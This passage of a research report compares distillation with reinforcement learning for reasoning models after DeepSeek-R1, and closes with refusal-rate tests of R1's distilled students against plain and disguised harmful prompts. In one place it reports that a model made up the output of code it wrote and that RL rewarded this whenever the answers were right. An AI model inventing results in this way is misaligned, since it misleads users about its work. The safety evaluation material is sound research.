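| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | +0.4 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | −3.7 | 62.8 |
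| MATH-500 | 93.2 | 95.4 | +2.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | +5.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (version 5) | 52.2 | 46.4 | −5.8 | 55.8 |

In Mistral's comparison, RL alone did better on MATH-500 and science, distillation did better on code and the 2025 AIME, and the two tied on the 2024 AIME. Mistral chose the distilled checkpoint by its 2024 AIME score, which slightly inflates distillation's result on that test.

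*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) averages each company's results. DeepSeek's distilled model averages 71.55 and its RL-only model 58.45, while Mistral's average 60.71 and 58.91. But the two companies' averages don't cover the same tests. Mistral's include an exam on which every model scored about 5%, and two results from majority voting. On the four tests that both companies reported, counting single attempts only, Mistral's distilled model averages 68.55 and its RL-only model 69.1, a gap of about half a point compared with DeepSeek's 13.

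In all these comparisons, the distilled model and the RL model learned from different questions. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, gave both methods the same questions. They used base models from three families and an existing GRPO framework, SimpleRL-Zoo. The teacher for nearly all the students was an RL-trained Qwen2.5-14B, which wrote one trace per question. The scores below are averages over three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school word problems), Minerva Math and MATH-500.

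| Starting model | Before training | Distilled | RL only | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | not run |
| Gemma-2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
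| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | not run |

RL beat distillation for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model tended to answer questions by writing Python code and then making up the code's output. RL rewarded this whenever the made-up output happened to be right, so the habit persisted. Distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no code. Here the teacher helped by showing the student a better method than the one it had, much as R1's traces did in Hu and colleagues' study.

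Javaheri and colleagues compared existing models with 32 billion parameters. DAPO averaged 93.6% on the same three tests, and a Qwen2.5-32B model distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%.

### What could explain the disagreement

RL results depend heavily on the recipe. DAPO and SimpleRL are both RL models built on Qwen2.5-32B, but in tests by Hu and colleagues, DAPO scored 50.6% on the 2024 AIME and SimpleRL scored 27.3%. That 23-point difference is nearly as large as the one DeepSeek found between distillation and RL. Javaheri and colleagues suspect that SimpleRL's training questions were too easy for a model of this size, since its developers had used the same set for 7-billion-parameter models. A comparison with one RL model therefore reflects that model's recipe and training questions as much as RL itself.

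The starting model matters too. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% on the 2024 AIME before one of its other RL experiments, almost twice what Hu and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-32B. A model that already solves a third of such problems gets a useful reward signal far more often. But the starting score can't fully explain the results, because Llama-3.2-3B scored just 2.2% before training and still gained more from RL than from distillation.

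Distillation can even harm a capable starting model. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), fine-tuning on the outputs of a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model lowered the student's MATH-500 score from 87.6% to 83.6% and its AIME 2024 score from 35.7% to 31.8%. RL, with a 20-billion-parameter model grading the answers, instead raised the scores to 89.6% and 39.3%. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning on narrow data can overwrite skills the model already had.

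The teachers were also very different. R1 was among the strongest reasoning models available when Hu and colleagues used it, whereas most of the students in Javaheri and colleagues' tests learned from a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote fairly ordinary solutions. Javaheri and colleagues also tried better teachers, but these did not reverse the result. The 7-billion-parameter student's average fell from 80.1% to 76.1% with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as the teacher, and to 54.4% with Qwen3-14B, a newer reasoning model.

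I would not conclude much about the value of strong teachers from those two results. The second student still solved 83.5% of the easy GSM8K problems but only 38.2% of MATH-500, down from 64.2% before any training. Javaheri and colleagues limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, and a student trained to write long traces would often run out of room on harder problems. The model that Hu and colleagues distilled from R1 averaged 4,239 tokens on MATH-500 problems. The limit probably kept these students from solving many problems, although a small student may also have trouble learning from a much more capable teacher, as earlier research cited in the paper found.

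The results also depend on the test and the grading method. DAPO learned only from problems with whole-number answers, and on one MATH-500 problem it correctly worked out 3/56 but then gave a whole number as its final answer. Hu and colleagues scored it at 68.0% on MATH-500, while Javaheri and colleagues, whose grading software is designed to ignore formatting, scored it at 91.6%. The lower figure might be more relevant to readers who need usable answers than to those interested in mathematical ability. The three tests in the 2026 comparison are also fairly easy for a 32-billion-parameter model. Both models scored above 90%, so RL's two-point lead is weak evidence about performance on AIME-level problems, where distillation from R1 had its biggest wins.

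Compute is the hardest factor to assess. Hu and colleagues used 16 GPUs for about three hours, and estimate that RL on a model of this size typically takes more than 64 GPUs for more than 48 hours. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1 and generate its traces. None of these groups compared distillation and RL using the same amount of compute.

*Scale or Reason?* does match compute, but Boizard and colleagues asked a different question, whether a developer should distill long reasoning traces into a small model or short answers into a larger one. They had Qwen3-235B answer every question once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, then trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on each set of answers. At equal size, the students trained on traces usually scored higher. On open-ended mathematics questions, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 66.3% with traces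 and 45.0% without.

But the traces were 5 to 20 times longer than the short answers, so training on them took much more compute. For the same training compute, a larger student trained on short answers generally matched or beat a smaller one trained on traces, although its advantage shrank as the models grew. Boizard and colleagues also found that students got most of the benefit when only a quarter to a half of their examples included reasoning. So even where distillation beats RL, long traces may not be the most compute-efficient way to improve a model, particularly on multiple-choice questions.

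### Correcting the student's own text

SFT on traces has a weakness no matter how good the teacher is. The student trains only on the teacher's text, but when it solves a problem it has to continue from its own. It will make mistakes the teacher never made, and it has not been trained to recover from them. Over thousands of tokens, one early mistake can lead it further and further from anything in its training data.

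Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post that the AI company published in October 2025, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but a beginner rarely reaches those positions. RL is more like playing game after game without a coach and learning only who won. On-policy distillation adds a coach who marks every move the beginner makes. It works as follows:

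1. The student writes its own response *y* to a problem *x*, as in RL.
2. The teacher processes the response and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. This takes a single pass through the teacher, which writes nothing.
3. For each token, the trainer subtracts the log-probability the student gave it from the log-probability the teacher gave it.
4. The trainer uses that difference where RL would use the advantage. Tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does become more probable, and the others become less probable.

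Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01. The difference in log probability is log(0.01/0.5), or −3.9, which is a strong push away from that token. If the teacher had given it 0.6, the difference would be +0.18, a slight push towards it.

Over many responses, this procedure minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the student to the teacher, a measure of how far apart their probabilities are:

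$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \Big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the student and π<sub>T</sub> is the teacher. The average is over text the student wrote. In SFT it is over text the teacher wrote, which amounts to minimising the divergence in the opposite direction. SFT penalises the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might write, which pushes it to cover all of the teacher's approaches, including some it can't carry out. On-policy distillation penalises the student for writing things the teacher would not, so the student can learn to use one approach well.

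An example from Thinking Machines shows how precise the corrections can be. In one test question, someone puts ice cubes in a hot frying pan, and the correct answer is that none are left because they melt. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, treated the question as plain arithmetic. Distillation most heavily penalised the tokens that began the student's mistakes. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from the preceding text. RL would have penalised every token in the response equally.

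Unlike SFT on traces, the method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which R1 can supply because its weights are public.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with RL directly. The Qwen team first distilled an 8-billion-parameter model using ordinary SFT, then continued from that same checkpoint with each method:

| Test | After SFT on traces | Then RL | Then on-policy distillation |
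|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU-hours | not given | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than RL on every test and took a tenth of the GPU-hours. This is the clearest compute comparison available, since both methods started from the same model, though the hours don't include training the teacher. The Qwen team also reported pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. RL left it unchanged on both AIME exams, while on-policy distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on one and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the other. Each increase is one problem out of 30, so it is weak evidence that the student could solve a wider range of problems.

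Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the result with public tools. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with traces from QwQ-32B, which brought the model to 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company estimated that continuing with SFT would have taken about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. On-policy distillation was about 9 times cheaper than that if the traces already existed, and about 30 times cheaper if the teacher model had to generate them. Both ratios are rough because they extrapolate a trend well past the data.

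On-policy distillation needs more than a teacher with higher test scores, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (ICML 2026). The student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher has to offer abilities that the student has not already met in training.

### Distillation first, then RL

DeepSeek wrote that RL gave its distilled models significant further gains, but published no figures. Outside groups have since published some. *Magistral* reports that Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored about 65% on the 2024 AIME after either distillation or RL alone, and 70.7% after distillation followed by RL. Mistral also fine-tuned its larger Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million public samples, including traces from R1, and then applied RL. RL added more than 10 points on the 2025 AIME and about 5 on LiveCodeBench, bringing the model to roughly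 R1's level in mathematics and code, but its GPQA score fell from 72.9% to 71.0%.

Javaheri and colleagues saw the same pattern in all five small models they trained both ways. The gains over RL alone were about 6 or 7 points for the Llama and Gemma models but only 0.5 to 1.3 points for the Qwen models.

Their explanation is that the two methods improve different things. Distillation spreads the student's probability over many of the teacher's approaches, so the student is more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, even if it often fails on a single try. RL concentrates probability on approaches that already work, so the student succeeds more often on a single try. After distillation, RL has more correct answers to reinforce. In the illustration, distillation would raise the success rate on a problem from 1% to perhaps 10%, and RL would then raise it further.

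*Sequential Beats Joint* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of this idea, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-8B as the teacher. One of its three logic tasks was Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about working out who is lying. The untrained student solved these puzzles in only 0.4% of attempts. RL alone raised that to 28.1%, on-policy distillation to 50.5%, and distillation followed by RL to 92.6%.

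The result was different on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to hit a target. RL alone scored 77.5% and on-policy distillation 54.6%, just under the teacher's 58.8%. A student trained only to imitate its teacher is unlikely to do better than the teacher, whereas RL rewards whatever gets the right answer. Distillation followed by RL again did best, with 89.6%.

| Average score | Logic (three tasks) | Mathematics (four tests) |
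|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 1.9 | 16.2 |
| RL only | 49.4 | 28.4 |
| On-policy distillation only | 53.9 | 31.0 |
| On-policy distillation, then RL | 80.6 | 31.8 |
| Teacher | 59.9 | 50.1 |

All the trained students had the same total number of training steps. On logic, distillation alone left the student 6 points behind a teacher with almost five times as many parameters, and adding RL put it more than 20 points ahead. On mathematics, the student stayed far below the teacher, and adding RL gained less than a point over distillation alone, a statistical tie. Li and colleagues suggest that the teacher had already had so much mathematical training that RL could add little once the student had imitated it.

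They also tried seven ways of using the reward and the teacher's corrections together. The best averaged 68.9% on logic, compared with 80.6% from using one after the other. Their analysis suggests that the two signals interfere when a model learns from both at once.

The kind of distillation that comes first also seems to matter. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, prepared Qwen3-8B in different ways, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, and then gave every version the same RL training. These are averages over eight text benchmarks:

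| Preparation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.48 | 51.90 |
| SFT on the teacher's traces | 37.75 | 47.48 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.02 | 59.18 |

The SFT model was the best of the three before RL and the worst afterwards, behind even the model with no preparation. This conflicts with the gains that Mistral and Javaheri and colleagues got from SFT followed by RL. SFT may have made the student too confident, which would hurt because RL can only learn from alternatives that the model tries. Dong and colleagues measured each model's uncertainty at words that steer its reasoning and found 0.97 for the unprepared model, 1.05 after on-policy distillation and only 0.24 after SFT. Mistral also found that its distilled model gave much less varied answers, and it raised the clipping limit further to encourage exploration, which may be why SFT helped there.

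Dong and colleagues also found that widening the range of problems a student can sometimes solve does not fully explain why distillation helps. Before RL, the unprepared model and the on-policy model solved almost the same share of problems at least once in 64 attempts (80.4% and 80.0%), yet their final scores were 7 points apart. The group hypothesizes that on-policy distillation brings the student closer to the teacher's probabilities without narrowing the range of answers it might try.

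They found a similar reversal when they changed the distillation objective for a model that handles images as well as text. Minimising the KL divergence from student to teacher gave the better model before RL (60.66 against 60.17), but minimising it in the other direction, still on the student's own text, gave the better model after RL (64.87 against 63.02). A developer who plans to use RL therefore can't choose a distillation method just by testing the models before RL. DeepSeek released its six students after SFT alone, so anyone who downloaded one could still add the RL step.

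## How did outside reasoning research change after R1?

To distil a reasoning model, an outside group needs a strong teacher, the text of that teacher's reasoning, and permission to train on it. DeepSeek supplied all three with R1 and its permissive licence. An English version of the press release, in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, confirms that the API returned R1's chain of thought, so groups did not need the hardware to run the model themselves.

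The text was also cheap, since DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens. If traces averaged 5,355 tokens, like the samples DeepSeek used to train its own student models, a thousand would cost about $12. A set as large as DeepSeek's, with 804,745 samples, would cost about $9,400, plus whatever was spent on discarded wrong answers. DeepSeek did not publish its samples, so outsiders began by making their own.

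### Rebuilding the traces

Within two days of R1's release, Bespoke Labs, a company that makes software for generating training data, had used R1 to train a smaller reasoning model. According to its *Bespoke-Stratos*, the company took the pipeline behind NovaSky's Sky-T1, replaced QwQ with R1 as the teacher, and produced about 17,000 traces in an hour and a half. The resulting 32-billion-parameter student scored 63.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 43.3% for Sky-T1. The stronger teacher probably explains much of that gain, but Bespoke Labs also fixed NovaSky's answer checker, which often failed to find the answer in correct solutions and discarded them. Using GPT-4o-mini as the checker raised the share of mathematics solutions kept from 25% to 73%.

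Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, set out to reproduce R1 in public. It ran R1 on 512 of its own H100 processors, generating 180,000 traces a day, to build a dataset covering 220,000 mathematics problems (Hugging Face, *Open R1*). The company announced that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on this data matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the replication attempts, lists the model at 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek reported 55.5% for its own. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on a later set of 100,000 R1 solutions to programming problems outscored R1 itself on very hard olympiad problems, according to the project's code page (Open R1, 2025).

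The largest of these efforts was a collaboration of more than a dozen universities and companies. Its datasets grew from 114,000 examples to 1.2 million (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025, *OpenThoughts*).

Other groups studied how little training data a reasoning model needs. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 26 minutes on 16 H100s. A week after releasing that model, the team had R1 answer the same 1,000 questions and trained a second model, s1.1, on the answers. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 solutions chosen from the output of R1, a model distilled from R1, other models and human experts. Several members of the LIMO team had also worked on the 2024 paper that warned the field against distilling o1.

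| Project | Teacher | Examples | Starting model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | mixed, including R1 | 817 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1 |
| s1 | Gemini | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 50.0 |
| s1.1 | R1 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 56.7 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | R1 | 17,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.3 |
| OpenThoughts, first version | R1 | 114,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68.0 |
| OpenR1-Math | R1 | 220,000 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 36.7 |
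| OpenThoughts, third version | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | 804,745 | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 |

Each group tested its own model, and the groups' scores are not closely comparable. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% in DeepSeek's tests, 51.3% in Guha and colleagues' and 43.3% in Bespoke Labs'. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 16.5% before training in one of these papers and 26.7% in another. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model's score could change between runs even with the same random seed, because a tiny numerical difference early in a long trace can change the rest of it. A five-point gap between two rows of this table means very little on a 30-problem exam.

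### Are a thousand traces enough?

Muennighoff and colleagues selected their thousand questions from a pool of 59,029, which they gathered from 16 sources and had Gemini answer. They removed badly formatted samples and every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. Then they repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with long traces.

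Selecting the traces seems to have helped. Training on a random thousand gave a score of 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50.0% for the selected thousand and 53.3% for the full 59,000. Training on the full set took 394 GPU-hours, and training on the selected thousand took 7. The last two scores differ by a single problem, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the large one. The experiment therefore rules out a huge benefit from the other 58,000 traces, but they could still provide a useful one.

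The s1 group then gained a few more points without further training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their software blocked the marker that ends the trace and inserted the word "Wait". The model then kept reasoning and sometimes corrected itself. Doing this up to six times raised the AIME score to 56.7%, after which it levelled off. The same method did not improve s1.1's AIME score.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so few examples can be enough because a modern model has already seen a great deal of reasoning in its trillions of pretraining tokens, and fine-tuning only activates it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the idea, calling the ability "latent in pretrained weights". Ye and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which had seen less and poorer mathematics in pretraining, on the same 817 solutions as a newer Qwen model. The older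 model scored 10.0% on AIME and the newer one scored 57.1%. That fits the idea well, although the two models differ in more than the mathematics they saw in pretraining.

The evidence is shakier for *LIMO*'s stronger claim, that a small, careful set beats a large, careless one. Ye and colleagues trained the same starting model on the 114,000 OpenThoughts examples and got 50.2% on AIME. According to Zhang and colleagues, the OpenThoughts team got 68.0% with the same data and starting model. The model trained on *LIMO*'s 817 examples beat the first score but fell 11 points short of the second. Perhaps Ye and colleagues trained on the large set with settings that suited their own small one.

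Student size matters too. All the impressive small-data results come from students with 32 billion parameters. Bespoke Labs' 17,000 traces raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 10.0% to 20.0%, while DeepSeek's student of that size scored 43.3% in the same tests. Guha and colleagues also worked mainly with students of that size, and their successive versions scored 14.3% with 17,000 examples, 29.3% with 114,000, 60.7% with a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. The questions and the teacher changed between versions, so the rise was not due to quantity alone. But when they kept the recipe fixed and increased the number of examples from 316 to 31,600, scores still rose at each step.

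A thousand good traces can be enough for a large student that already knows the mathematics, while a smaller one needs far more. A bigger set may also help a student do well on a wider range of tasks. Bespoke Labs trained a 32-billion-parameter student on fewer traces than DeepSeek used. In its tests, that student came within a few points of DeepSeek's on AIME and beat it on MATH-500, but solved 26.2% of the hard LiveCodeBench problems against 38.2% for DeepSeek's.

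### Right answers and right order

Choosing traces by hand or by filter assumes that someone knows what makes a trace good. DeepSeek had kept only correct ones. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li and Cao, members of the Berkeley team behind Sky-T1, and their colleagues tested whether correctness mattered by deliberately damaging the training data. They altered 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview in different ways and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version.

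| Training traces | AIME 2024 | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
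| All reasoning steps deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 |

Scrambling most of the numbers in the training examples, which produced nonsense like "1 + 1 = 3", lowered scores by about four points on average. Shuffling the steps lowered them by ten and wiped out the whole benefit of training. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the student mostly learns the structure of long reasoning (trying something, checking it, going back) and that the content of each step matters little. Updating fewer than 5% of the model's parameters worked about as well as full training, which also suggests that the student learns a habit more than a body of knowledge.

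Their summary plays down wrong answers a little too much. The average loss was 3.2 points, but on AIME, the hardest of the four tests, the score fell from 40.0% to 30.0%. That is a difference of three problems, so it could be chance, but it could also mean that correctness matters more for hard problems. Most of the reasoning in a trace with a wrong final answer may also be sound.

The Berkeley result on words like "wait" and the apparently conflicting result from Hu and colleagues can both be true. Hu and colleagues' distilled model lost 11 points when they blocked it from writing such words, but it had already learned to rely on them. The Berkeley student models learned to recheck their work without ever seeing those words.

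Other groups also found that distillation tolerates wrong answers in the training data. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of s1's training solutions as correct, and 63.0% of s1.1's. Guha and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, as part of over a thousand experiments that each changed one step of the data recipe. None of their filters for bad answers beat keeping everything. The filter that removed traces with long paragraphs clearly hurt performance, though DeepSeek had applied a similar rule to its own data.

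The choice of questions mattered more. Guha and colleagues trained better student models on problems from one or two good sources than on a mix of 16. Favoring problems that a language model rated as hard or answered at length also helped. Asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question worked about as well as finding 16 times as many questions.

Within five months of R1's release, Guha and colleagues had found a better source of the reasoning traces it had made popular. Their least expected result was that students taught by QwQ-32B, the finished version of Alibaba's preview model, scored about two points higher on average than students taught by R1. R1 itself had beaten QwQ by 8 points on graduate-level science and by 23 on an engineering entrance exam. Guha and colleagues used QwQ as the teacher for their final dataset, and the 7-billion-parameter model they trained on it beat DeepSeek's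 student of that size by 12.4 points on average across 12 tests.

The choice of teacher could still make a big difference. Replacing Gemini's traces with R1's on the same 1,000 questions raised s1's score on the 2025 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%.

### The groups that chose trial and error

Other researchers took up R1-Zero instead and tried to reproduce DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on models they could afford to train. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives their recipes:

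| Project | Starting model | Training questions | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | not given | PPO |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 | PPO |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | PPO |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | DAPO |

Three of the four used PPO instead of DeepSeek's GRPO. Two started from Qwen2.5-32B, on which DeepSeek's own RL run had performed worse than distillation.

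Most of the work in these projects went into the questions. To get answers that a program could check, the Open-Reasoner-Zero team removed proofs and multiple-choice problems, and the DAPO team rewrote its problems to have whole-number answers. Partway through training, the Open-Reasoner-Zero team also used its model to pick out 13,000 hard problems to train on further. Less data can be enough for RL too, as in *LIMR* (2025), where 1,389 selected problems worked as well as the full set of 8,523 they came from.

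Many groups combined distillation with reinforcement learning (RL), and DeepSeek's small distilled models made that easy. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, describes a team that applied RL to the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, using 7,000 examples, for $42. The resulting model outscored o1-preview on the 2024 AIME. Raschka also cites another team's warning that such gains are not always statistically significant.

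### How far did the field turn towards distillation?

Outside research turned partly towards distillation after R1, but RL is at least as prominent in the tables of Zhang and colleagues' survey. Apart from DeepSeek's own entries, the tables list 8 projects that built sets of reasoning traces, 15 models trained with RL, and 16 public datasets made for RL. These counts allow only a rough comparison, because they depend on what the survey included and because a dataset is not the same unit as a model. Still, they make it hard to argue that distillation crowded RL out.

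Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that almost all RL work on language models so far in 2025 "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

The two lines of work also shared data and models. Open-Reasoner-Zero drew more than half of its questions mainly from the dataset that Hugging Face had built for distillation. Another RL project, Skywork-OR1, used the R1-Distill models to rate how hard each problem was. In the other direction, Light-R1 picked the problems for its distillation set with a small model that had been distilled from R1 and then trained with RL.

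By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, making it the most popular open-weight model on the site. That count includes hobbyists and automated systems as well as researchers, and it doesn't show what anyone did with the model. Downloads of Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math* (2025) may be better evidence of research habits. Its collection page listed 15,100 downloads for the trace dataset and 71 for the model Hugging Face had trained on it. The site's counters normally cover only the previous month, but the difference suggests that people wanted the traces to train their own models.

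DeepSeek compared distillation with RL on the same 32-billion-parameter model. The effect of that comparison on outside research is harder to separate from the effect of cheap traces, but there are some clues. NovaSky and the Shanghai group had distilled reasoning models before R1 came out, and s1's first version did not use R1's text. Guha and colleagues credit the visible traces of Gemini, QwQ and R1 with opening up the approach, and DeepSeek's strong students with showing its promise. Hugging Face likewise pointed to the 7-billion-parameter student's AIME score. Both cite how good the students were, not whether distillation had beaten RL on the same model. The groups with the most reason to be discouraged by DeepSeek's comparison still ran RL on the same starting model.

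The traces and the strong student models were probably the main cause of the change. The comparison gave researchers evidence that distillation was a sensible choice, but a thousand traces cost about $12, so a university group could try it even without that evidence.

### Who may learn from whom

R1 also changed the argument over access. A company can stop outsiders from copying its model by hiding the model's reasoning, but they can still get good reasoning text from a comparable model whose reasoning is freely available. Muennighoff and colleagues tried Claude 3.7, a closed model from Anthropic, as a teacher too, and its students did worse than R1's. R1 also came with clear permission for this use.

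DeepSeek was less open about its own data sources. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company zero on each of its first ten indicators, which cover where training data comes from, whom the developer pays for it and how the developer treats user data. DeepSeek scored on the indicators for synthetic data because its paper explains how models generated part of the training text.

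That secrecy makes it hard to tell whether DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's output, as some suspected. Sun called DeepSeek's denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". The RL reproductions give the denial only limited support, because most of them started from Qwen2.5 models, which are newer than the model DeepSeek used to rule out leaked reasoning traces.

The open datasets carried over very little of any teacher's safety training. Of the datasets the survey lists, only DeepSeek's own and one other include anything besides reasoning problems, so nearly all the outside students learned from mathematics, code, science and puzzles, with no examples of refusing a request. Most of these students started from instruction-tuned models, so, unlike five of DeepSeek's six students, they already had some refusal training that distillation could weaken.

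## Are the distilled models less safe than their teacher and their starting models?

Only one of DeepSeek's six distilled models, the 70-billion-parameter one, started from a model that already refused harmful requests, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For the other five, whether distillation made them less safe depends on which model they are compared with.

All six distilled models can be compared with R1 to see how much of the teacher's caution reached them. Comparing a student with its starting model shows how much caution the training removed, but this makes sense mainly for the 70-billion-parameter student. Researchers can test the other five against their base models, but a base model given a request for malware might write the malware or a forum thread complaining about malware, and neither would reflect a decision to comply or refuse.

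Many studies use neither baseline and instead compare the student with the instruction-tuned model of the same family and size, such as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for the 14-billion-parameter student. Alibaba built that model from the same base model that DeepSeek used for the student. The comparison helps someone choosing between the two, but much of the gap may come from safety training that Alibaba did and DeepSeek did not, rather than from a loss caused by distillation.

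### Compared with R1

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, tested R1 and all six students on two sets of harmful prompts. StrongReject has about 310 requests that break common usage policies, asked plainly. From WildJailbreak they drew 250 prompts in which a language model had disguised the harmful request. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, judged each response, including the reasoning trace. These are the safe-response rates, in percent, with one response per prompt and no randomness in the sampling:

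| Model | Starting model | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B student | base (mathematics) | 19.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-7B student | base (mathematics) | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| Llama-8B student | base | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-14B student | base | 42.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen-32B student | base | 50.5 | 57.2 |
| Llama-70B student | instruction-tuned | 55.3 | 67.2 |
| R1 | base | 84.7 | 62.8 |

The distilled models were far less safe than R1 on plain requests. Even the safest of them responded unsafely to 45% of the prompts, about three times R1's rate.

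The gap mostly closed on disguised requests, and the 70-billion-parameter student beat R1 by 11 prompts out of 250, which could easily be chance. When Jiang and colleagues ran 50 of these prompts five times each with random sampling, R1 led 72.4% to 71.6%, or two responses out of 250. The two models are about equally safe on this set. The other five students trailed R1 by 6 to 14 points.

The smallest student gave safe responses much more often to disguised requests than to plain ones, even though the disguise is meant to make refusing harder. A likely explanation is that a 1.5-billion-parameter model often loses track of a long, elaborate prompt and writes something harmless but useless, which Llama Guard would count as safe. The safe-response rate therefore includes useless answers as well as refusals, especially for weak models.

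Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety improves with size within the R1 family. The table shows that trend, but the students' starting models also differ. The two smallest students began as mathematics models and the largest as an instruction-tuned model. The group also tested QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model with visible traces. It gave safe responses to 97.1% of the StrongReject prompts, well above R1, while a student with the same number of parameters gave safe responses to 50.5%. A small model can evidently learn to refuse these requests if trained to.

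Another cause of the safety gap between R1 and its students is that the students' traces came from Dev2, before R1's harmlessness training. Even a student that copied Dev2 perfectly might be less safe than the finished R1, which is the model outside researchers tested.

DeepSeek reported its own safety tests of R1 in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The safety report is about eleven pages long and covers standard benchmarks, an in-house set sorted by type of risk, other languages and jailbreaking. All three of its results tables are about R1. The supplement's tables on the six distilled models give their training settings and reasoning scores. DeepSeek published detailed mathematics results for these models, which anyone could download, but no comparable safety results.

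The same report describes a risk control system outside the model that uses a written prompt to review conversations for risk. DeepSeek can run such a filter on its own service, but it is not part of the weights, so any score that includes the filter does not apply to a downloaded copy of R1 or a student. Jiang and colleagues warn that outside filters may have raised the scores of two closed models in their tests, from Google and Moonshot, but they do not list R1 among them.

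### A test where the teacher is not the safer model

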